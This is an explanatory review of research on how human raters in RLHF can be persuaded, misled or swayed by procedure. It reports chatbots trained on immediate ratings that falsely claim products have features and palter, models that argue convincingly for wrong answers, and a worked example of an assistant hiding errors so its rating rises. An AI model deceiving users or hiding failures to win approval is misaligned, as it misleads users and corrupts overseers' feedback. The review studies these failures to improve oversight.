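| None | – | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

People working alone were wrong about 30% of the time, so many of those who followed Claude to a wrong answer would have chosen it anyway. The 15-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of its influence than the 45.7% compliance rate. (The two columns don't add up exactly because on forecasting questions the persuaders had to guess the right answer from recent trends.)

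The effects of truthful and false arguments aren't directly comparable, because truthful arguments could only correct the 30% of answers that would otherwise have been wrong, whereas false arguments could change any of the 70% that would have been right. Assuming nobody was pushed away from the answer they heard argued for, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 points out of 29.8) and reversed about 22% of those that would have been right (15.1 out of 70.2). For human persuaders, the same calculation gives 26% and 11%. By this measure, truthful arguments were more effective, probably in part because many quiz takers already knew the answers.

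A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, and a partly different set of questions gave a similar result. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer, and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 from human persuaders, and more often used words of total certainty such as "absolutely" and "completely". In an exploratory analysis, those words statistically accounted for part of Claude's lead over human persuaders, but they may just accompany other features of its style. The lead may not be general, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between language models and humans. For measuring how easily people are swayed, the comparison with people working alone matters more than the comparison with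 human persuaders.

Claude's influence faded during the quiz. At the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than with human persuaders. It then fell by about one point per question, while human persuaders' influence stayed level. Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. Compliance with those arguments fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points from the first question to the last, while compliance with its arguments for right answers did not fall significantly.

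Some quiz takers apparently noticed that Claude was misleading them. Those who stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. The experiment ended with the quiz, so it doesn't show how long the false beliefs lasted.

People need either some knowledge of their own or feedback to notice that an adviser is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used harder two-option questions, on which students in a preliminary test averaged only 47%, and varied how often an AI adviser had been right in earlier conversations. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that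 feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively. The growing resistance in the quiz may therefore have depended on questions easy enough for people to tell that the persuader was wrong.

These quizzes measured people's answers, but people can be persuaded without rating the persuader highly. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) measured both belief and ratings. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated it as more informative and collaborative when it had argued for the conspiracy theory. Training on those ratings would have rewarded the model for promoting conspiracy theories. Later corrections reversed the change in belief.

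Arguments can also shift ratings on subjects that people know well. Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. On average, ratings rose when a language model had written an argument for the answer and fell when it had written one against it.

### Checking a system that is usually right

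The quiz takers had little time and weren't allowed to search the web. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers plenty of time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they

1. stated how likely they thought each of the two options was to be correct,
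2. read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and stated their confidence again,
3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them on average, even when the answers were wrong. Over the whole procedure, their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to distinguish the two. But their final accuracy was 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer. About half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer. This group scored 73%, which was not a significant difference.

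The last 39 participants' confidence in wrong answers still rose after research, even though they could earn a 15-dollar bonus for each correct answer.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, quotes some participants' explanations. One had found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct. Another couldn't make sense of a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually right. Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

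Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Another possibility is that online material is misleading on the same questions GPT-4 gets wrong, so even an unbiased researcher might become more confident in the wrong answer.

A comparison group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to decide between the explanations, but the pattern suggests that seeing GPT-4's answers brought both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's own accuracy.

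### Showing arguments for both sides

Recchia and colleagues had earlier tested a simple remedy on 192 people. Each person answered four questions from the same fields after chatting with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options.

The arguments did not significantly improve scores overall. People who read them scored 73% and the others scored 69%, while accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. But the arguments did make people more cautious. After the conversation, the odds they gave to the model's answer had risen about threefold on average, compared with fivefold for the others. People who read the arguments were also more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

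Caution had a cost, because trust in a system that is right three times out of four usually pays off. People who had read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329. (The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true, so lower is better.)

Full debates, in which two models reply to each other, have had clearer benefits. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two claims about little-known technologies before and after reading arguments from Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate between two copies of the model, but barely changed after a conversation with a single advocate (51% before, 49% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found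 that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single advocate. The single advocate tended to raise their confidence whether or not it was right.

In both studies the single advocate argued for a randomly assigned side, so following it was no better than guessing. Debate may still do no better than simply trusting a system that is right 75% of the time. An accuracy of 58% on questions with two options means that 42% of answers were wrong, and convincing falsehoods could account for many of those errors.

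### Useful and exploitable deference

The three main experiments made it hard for people to find the truth in different ways. The mathematics contractors had everything they needed to find the error, but less than a minute or so to do it. The quiz takers faced a partner who argued back, and those who recognised a falsehood became harder to persuade. The freelancers had time and the internet, and nobody was trying to mislead them, but they expected the system to be right and often treated a search that found nothing as confirmation. More time would probably have helped the contractors, but the freelancers also needed a reason to doubt the answer.

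Deferring to a system that knows more is often sensible. Deference is useful if it makes a rater more accurate on the answers the system actually gives, but it can still be exploitable if it would also lead the rater to accept wrong answers the system could give.

Suppose that a share $q$ of a system's answers are right. Its arguments raise people's accuracy by $t$ points when the answer is right and lower it by $w$ points when the answer is wrong. The overall change in accuracy is

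$$q\,t - (1 - q)\,w.$$

In the quiz, $t$ was 12.2 and $w$ was 15.1 for Claude, so its arguments would help quiz takers on average if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. At 75%, they would gain about 5 points, assuming they responded to each argument as they did in the experiment. Even then, arguing for a wrong answer would win over an extra 15 people in every hundred, and training on their approval would reward Claude for those arguments.

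An extreme case is a rater who accepts every answer from a system that is right 75% of the time. This rater is 75% accurate, about as good as the freelancers after 20 minutes of research, but has a false positive rate of 100%, and would go on approving every answer if further training made the system less accurate. A rater who rejects every answer has a false positive rate of zero but is right only 25% of the time. The first rater would look perfect in a study that measured only how often people accept true answers, and the second would look perfect in one that measured only how often they reject false ones. Studies therefore need to measure how both true and false answers sway the same people, at similar levels of difficulty.

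People can also defer selectively without being able to spot a system's mistakes. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that people did best on factual questions when they exchanged few messages with the chatbot. This suggests that they answered the questions they knew and deferred on the rest. That strategy raises accuracy as long as people know things the chatbot doesn't, but it doesn't protect them from the chatbot's mistakes on the questions where they defer.

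## Ratings given before and after the outcome is known

The readers, programmers and quiz takers judged answers that were already right or wrong, but the quality of much everyday advice depends on what happens later. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy rates the conversation right away, before knowing how good the television is. The rating therefore includes a prediction about the television, and much of the information behind that prediction came from the chatbot.

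In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a variant of RLHF in which a rater sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

### Two values for the same conversation

Let $s$ be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including what the products are really like. Let $z$ be the person's state of mind, including anything the chatbot has led them to believe. $EU(s, z)$ is the utility the person can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on $z$. The foresight value averages this over the person's own beliefs $b$, and the hindsight value averages it over the probabilities $P$ of a "world model" that simulates outcomes:

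$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s, z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[EU(s, z)]$$

The developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so nothing the chatbot tells the customer can make the world model's predictions more favorable. Those predictions may still be inaccurate.

In the shopping task, buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1. In one published dialogue, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said two of them had it, while one trained with hindsight said none did.

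Suppose the false assurance leaves the customer 90% sure that the cheaper of the two is suitable. The foresight value of buying it is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets have 8K | Buys the cheaper one | 0.8 | −1 |
| No set has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the ratings follow these values, the false answer gets the higher rating before delivery but the lower one after it. With ratings given after delivery, the chain in the earlier diagram runs from output to belief to purchase to outcome to rating. The chain still includes the customer's belief, so the chatbot may still have an incentive to influence it. But the chatbot now gains only from beliefs that lead to good purchases.

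### Shoppers who rated twice

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one imaginary shopping trip. Participants saw a list of products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask a chatbot about the feature or the price. One of two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback, had written the chatbot's replies in advance.

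After deciding whether to buy, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The experimenters used this choice to measure regret.

| Chatbot's training | First rating | Second rating | Utility obtained | Regret rate |
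|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Shoppers advised by the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, which would have scored 0. But the first ratings were nearly the same for both chatbots, and those for the first chatbot did not correlate significantly with the utility people obtained.

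The 0.05-point difference in first ratings is indistinguishable from zero, given about a hundred people per chatbot and ratings that typically varied by a full point. The human study therefore shows only that people didn't initially rate bad advice lower, not that they rated it higher. A direct test would have given similar shoppers either a false or an honest answer to the same question and compared their first ratings.

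### Training on early and late ratings

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer whose feedback trained the chatbots. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, chose what to buy and picked the shop it rated more satisfactory. In the hindsight condition, it was given the outcome of the purchase before comparing the shops. Each task used 10,000 comparisons for training.

Liang and colleagues used two training methods. PPO uses a reward model, while DPO adjusts the chatbot on the comparisons directly. The results for Llama 2 7B in the shopping task, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1, were:

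| Method | Feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Ratings rose almost to the maximum under immediate feedback, while utility fell far below zero. Hindsight feedback led to much lower ratings but made the advice useful. Simulated restaurant and course recommendations showed the same pattern. The simulated outcomes didn't need to be very accurate. PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the small chatbot model served as its own world model.

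*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, examined what the trained chatbots claimed about the cheapest product. When the chatbot had no information about the feature the customer wanted, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after training on immediate feedback. When the chatbot had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. In a regression covering four tactics, the one associated with the largest drop in utility after training was "paltering", or misleading people with statements that are literally true. The drop was 0.89, up from 0.49 before training.

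These runs show that a model trained on ratings from a simulated customer can learn to exploit a rater's predictions. How well this applies to people depends on how accurate the simulation is. *RLHS* checked this by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority every time. This suggests the simulation is accurate in clear cases, but a majority vote doesn't show how many people disagreed, and ten scenarios is a very small sample.

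### Raters who see only part of the work

Rating after the outcome is known helps only if the outcome reveals something the rater had missed. In the software-installation example from Lang and colleagues, the rater never sees more than the log.

The assistant has installed a driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second package. Success adds 10 points, a failure with a visible error message subtracts 5, and a failure with a hidden one subtracts 6.

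In the first case below, installation succeeds half the time, and the rater thinks a log that doesn't mention the second package is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. In the second case, installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that such a log means a hidden failure.

| Assistant's policy | First case: true value | First case: value to rater | Second case: true value | Second case: value to rater |
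|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the package | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to attempt the task and show any errors, but hiding them looks better to the rater. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors, and the rater overestimates that policy by 1.5 points on average, which is called deceptive inflation.

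In the second case, the assistant should skip the package. But this suspicious rater judges a silent log harshly, so RLHF selects the policy of trying anyway and showing the errors. The rater now has an accurate picture, but the assistant loses 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", meaning that the assistant corrects an underestimate of its work while doing the work less well. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting defending last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

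They prove that these two failures cover every case in which RLHF picks a worse policy because of what the rater can't see, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. The reason is simple bookkeeping. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value in the rater's eyes, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average over- and underestimates. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

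If RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$. So it must have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both. In this case, a higher $E^+$ means deceptive inflation, and a lower $E^-$ means overjustification. Both trusting and suspicious raters can therefore mislead training, and making raters more sceptical may just replace one failure with the other.

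### Correcting for what the rater believes

If the developers knew exactly what the rater would believe after seeing any possible log, they could credit each rating to the events the rater had imagined instead of the events that took place. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball. Evaluators watching on video thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could conclude from their praise that people value grasping, and reward actual grasping.

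Sometimes this recovers the true reward completely. But the ratings depend only on the average value of the events the rater considers possible, so two reward functions with the same averages produce the same ratings. In the installation example, a log that reports success looks identical whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, a true value of 11 in both would produce the same ratings as values of 1 with messages on and 21 with messages off. Even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs and more ratings of the same kind, a system could infer the second pair of values and would then learn to switch the messages off.

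Lang and colleagues used a synthetic rater in four test cases to compare ordinary RLHF with a version that was given the rater's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four, while the version given the beliefs found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings in that case had also left the reward ambiguous. They prove that, without such ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

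Knowing what raters believe is harder. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people hold probabilities over whole sequences of events, and suggest modelling beliefs about a few features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. Nobody has a list of the features a rater uses, but they show that a broader model can replace the true one. The broader model must be able to express every reward and rating pattern that the true one allows, and still leave no ambiguity. This remains a theoretical proposal, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that specifying belief states by hand doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks.

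### Explaining the fall in ratings

The shoppers' second ratings can reveal a mistaken belief without a model of that belief. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the same people rated the same conversation 1.09 points lower once they knew the outcome. The simplest explanation is that the new information corrected their beliefs while their values stayed the same. Asking a second time doesn't by itself lower ratings, since ratings of the other chatbot stayed level.

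Some of the fall in ratings may be a reaction to having heard something false, as well as disappointment with the product. The study also couldn't have detected a change in what people wanted, because the experimenters had told them what to want. The study therefore supports a model in which raters' beliefs can be influenced and their values are fixed, but doesn't test it against one in which values change too.

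A rating that stays the same after the outcome is known is harder to interpret, because the rater may still not know about a better option. Liang and colleagues describe a failure of their own method in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models were known to have them, at 950 and 770 dollars, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the 950-dollar model did. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. The study's scoring rule gives this purchase $770/950 = 0.81$ instead of 1, but a customer who learns only about the product they bought has no reason to lower the rating. Similarly, non-buyers in the human study would never have found out if a chatbot had wrongly told them that nothing suited them.

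A longer wait doesn't necessarily solve this. Liang and colleagues prove that when a rater sees $N$ further steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible in a step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But this takes for granted that the rater values those steps correctly. The dishwasher's owner could wait for years without learning about the cheaper model.

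People who take personal advice may see the outcome and still not know whether the advice helped, because they can't see how things would have gone without it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of those who had received advice on such problems said they had followed it, but their well-being was no different from that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies.

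The later rating may also come from a person whose preferences have shifted. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people were assigned to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, with which they discussed personal matters for three weeks, or to a group without one. Users of the flattering AI came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring its advice over that of friends and family than users of the neutral AI did. The shift is small, but if these people rated the AI again, the new rating would reflect preferences the AI had helped to form, and it could match the first exactly despite that influence.

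## Raters swayed by the rating procedure itself

A person's rating can depend on how the question is worded, what else is on the screen and what training the person has had, even when none of the answers is written to mislead them. This complicates the choice of a rater model, because researchers usually pick the model that best predicts people's recorded choices, and people might have chosen differently under a different procedure.

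The most controlled experiments use a simple driving game instead of a chatbot. The experimenters set the game's rewards and teach them to the raters, so if two groups rate differently under different procedures, the difference is unlikely to come from their values.

### Judging a path by its score or by its decisions

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two models of human raters. The raters judge a game in which a van crosses a grid towards a destination. They see two short stretches of driving, called segments, and say which they prefer.

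The usual model assumes that people compare partial return, the total reward collected during each segment. If the two segments have partial returns $R_1$ and $R_2$, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead compare regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible driving. Let $V_{\text{start}}$ be the most the van could earn from where the segment starts, and $V_{\text{end}}$ the most it can still earn from where the segment ends. When every move has a certain result, the regret $G$ of a segment with partial return $R$ is

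$$G = V_{\text{start}} - (R + V_{\text{end}}).$$

A segment without mistakes has a regret of zero. Since lower regret is better, the order of subtraction in the formula changes:

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_2 - G_1)}}.$$

Suppose the van is six moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 from the total, a coin adds 1, and arriving adds 50, so the best possible total is 44. One segment shows the van making three moves straight towards the destination, and the other shows it making three moves directly away and picking up a coin on the way.

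| Segment | Partial return | Most it can still earn | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | 47 | 0 |
| Away from it, with a coin | −2 | 41 | 5 |

The partial-return model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the detour, because it has the higher score so far, while the regret model predicts that over 99% will prefer the direct route. Knox and colleagues give another example, in which a car speeding towards a wall scores better than one that has just escaped a crash with a scrape, as long as the clip ends before the impact.

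### Choosing between the models by fit

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They first taught everyone the game's rewards as sums of money. They dropped people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a path that hit a sheep, the worst outcome.

Each rater model gives a probability to every choice a person made, and the better model gives higher probabilities. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is that probability. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. The experimenters fitted one number for each model, the scale of the rewards, and tested the models on held-out choices.

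The regret model fitted people's choices better than the partial return model, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, but neither predicted individual choices well. A model would get a loss of 0.57 by giving every choice people made a probability of about 57%, and a loss of 0.62 by giving each one about 54%.

A separate analysis supports the idea that raters considered more than the score. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, raters tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position.

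Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret identify the best behaviour, which is a reason besides fit to prefer the regret model. Choices based on partial return can fail to do this. Suppose someone adds a constant $c$ to the reward for every move. Two three-move segments each gain $3c$, so the difference in partial return stays the same, and so do the predicted choices. But if a move earns 1 instead of costing 1, the van does best by driving forever and never delivering anything. A partial-return learner couldn't tell which of these rewards the rater had in mind, even from unlimited choices between segments of equal length.

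This affected what the system learned from real people. With small sets of preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With large sets, both models did, but the experimenters had collected an extra batch of comparisons to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return model produced worse driving than random moves.

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good driving, which is less likely when they know little about the task. Knox and colleagues also suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface could influence which they judge.

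### Steering raters towards a model

Hatgis-Kessell and several of the same co-authors tested that suspicion. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to a control group, a group steered towards partial return or a group steered towards regret.

In the first experiment, raters saw a number beside each path, either its score so far or its "opportunity cost", meaning its regret. Nobody told them to use the number. Between 39 and 43 people per group passed the checks.

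In the training experiment, ten people per group learned to calculate the relevant figure and practised using it to choose between paths, with feedback. The experimenters then asked them directly which path had the higher figure.

The rewording experiment had nine people per group and changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

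The table gives the share of choices that match the intended model when it always predicts the path with the better figure.

| Intervention | Match with partial return, control to treated | Match with regret, control to treated |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 48.6% to 75.3% | 55.9% to 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% to 75.5% | 68.8% to 75.4% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% to 65.2% | 69.9% to 68.7% |
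| Training, then a new game | 60.0% to 86.3% | 72.9% to 72.6% |

The most striking result came from showing raters the figures, which moved conformity by 20 to 27 points without any instruction. The training result is less surprising and mainly shows that raters can follow a rule, since the final question asked for the figure they had learned to calculate.

Rewording the question moved people about ten points towards partial return but did not significantly move them towards regret. It's debatable whether this counts as swaying them, since someone who is asked about immediate outcomes and answers on that basis has understood the question. The risk is that a developer treats the answer as a general preference.

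In the new game, the van became a spaceship and the rewards changed. Training towards partial return carried over, but training towards regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell suggests that people were tired. Those trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to work out the figure, although they agreed with the rule more. Another possible reason is that the control group already matched regret 73% of the time, and training had reached only 75% in the original game. Ten people per group is too few to tell which explanation is right.

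The small groups are a general weakness. Ten people produced about 500 choices, but choices by the same person tend to be alike, so they carry less information than 500 independent ones. The experimenters also removed 33 of the 60 people in the rewording experiment for poor comprehension or inattention. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

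The effect of a question's wording can be hard to predict. A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. The experimenters asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people consider where the van ended up. By the likelihood measure, the question moved people's preferences significantly towards the regret model, which is based on the quality of the decision, but not significantly towards the model the experimenters intended.

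People can also ignore a score on the screen. In a robotics experiment from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animations, each with its total reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker. When the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect, most of them preferred the other one.

### Wording and purpose in other ratings

Partial return and regret differ only when a rater judges a sequence of steps. As Hatgis-Kessell notes, most RLHF for language models treats a whole answer as a single step, which removes the difference. The game therefore can't show how much a procedure changes ratings of text.

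In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In the first, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The second contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, including 281 cases in which the same person rated two prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

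Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct such judgements on the spot, so there may be no stable preference for the rating to measure. They found that inconsistent raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Dropping the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

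People may also respond differently if they know what their responses are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people decide whether to accept proposed splits of a small sum of money. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair splits more often, even when it cost them money. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), the researchers ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, and the change persisted after the training ended. These people were apparently trying to teach the AI fairness, so their choices were deliberate but didn't show how they would otherwise have behaved.

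Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out in *Opting In?* that privacy rules increasingly require companies to tell people about AI training and ask for consent. The notice may change people's behaviour, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

### Swapped choices that raters didn't notice

Raters who hold their preferences firmly should object when told they made the opposite choice. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a method from psychology. In "choice blindness" experiments, people choose between two things, such as photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly swaps their choice before asking them to explain it.

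Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public RLHF dataset. On some trials, a new page then showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For each person, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected. The pages didn't label the answer A or B or show the other answer.

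Raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters reported none of the four they saw. One rater had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

The justification drew on the substituted answer, as in that example, in only 21% of the swaps. In 34.5%, it still described the answer the person had chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match to either (for example, "Good response. I like it"). Some people may have remembered their choice and barely read the new page, or noticed the swap and said nothing. The 91% figure therefore measures how rarely people objected, and a smaller share defended the wrong answer.

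The raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs may also have been close, and a swap between two similar answers is easier to miss. The rate of missed swaps doesn't estimate how many RLHF labels are wrong, because an ordinary rating platform records the first click without swapping it. The experiment does show that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch recording errors.

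Wu ran a parallel test on fifteen language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model compared two answers and gave reasons for its choice. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

The models could still read their earlier reply, whereas people in the human experiment couldn't reread the answers. When that reply contained only a choice and no reasons, four models accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still almost never accepted it.

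Explicit pressure had a much larger effect. When the message described the choice correctly but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time. Wu excluded two models from this comparison because of a coding error. Replacing people with these judges would reduce one weakness but add susceptibility to explicit pressure.

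### Corrupted labels in reward models

Wu also trained reward models on the same dataset after randomly reversing some of its labels. The margin, the average amount by which the preferred answer outscored the rejected one, halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for a small model and 32.6% for a larger one. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer changed much less. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

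The Bradley–Terry formula predicts roughly this pattern. Suppose people prefer one answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of two points. Reversing 16% of the labels at random lowers the recorded share to about 76% and the fitted lead to about 1.1 points. The better answer is still ahead, so a test that only checks the order shows little change. A smaller lead isn't very harmful in itself, since the scale of the scores is arbitrary.

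A test of answer selection gives better evidence of harm. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. According to a reward model trained on the original labels, picking improved the answers less as more labels were wrong, and not at all at 50%, where the labels carry no information. But the corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers they could choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

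The damage from wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact. Wu connects this with choice blindness, because the language-model judges accepted a false attribution more often when their original preference was weak. The human experiment doesn't establish the same pattern in people.

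### A model of a person and an interface

In the driving game, the raters had learned the same rewards, but choices matched partial return 48.6% of the time without a score on the screen and 75.3% of the time with one. A researcher who compared the two rater models only on people who saw the score might well have concluded that people judge by partial return. The best-fitting model therefore describes people using a particular interface. It may fail if a company rewords the question, replaces comparisons with thumbs-up buttons or hires raters with different training.

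A person chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $P(a \text{ over } b \mid r, i)$, where $r$ is what the person values and $i$ is the interface. If every rater uses the same interface, $i$ never varies, and the data can't separate its effect from that of $r$, no matter how much we collect.

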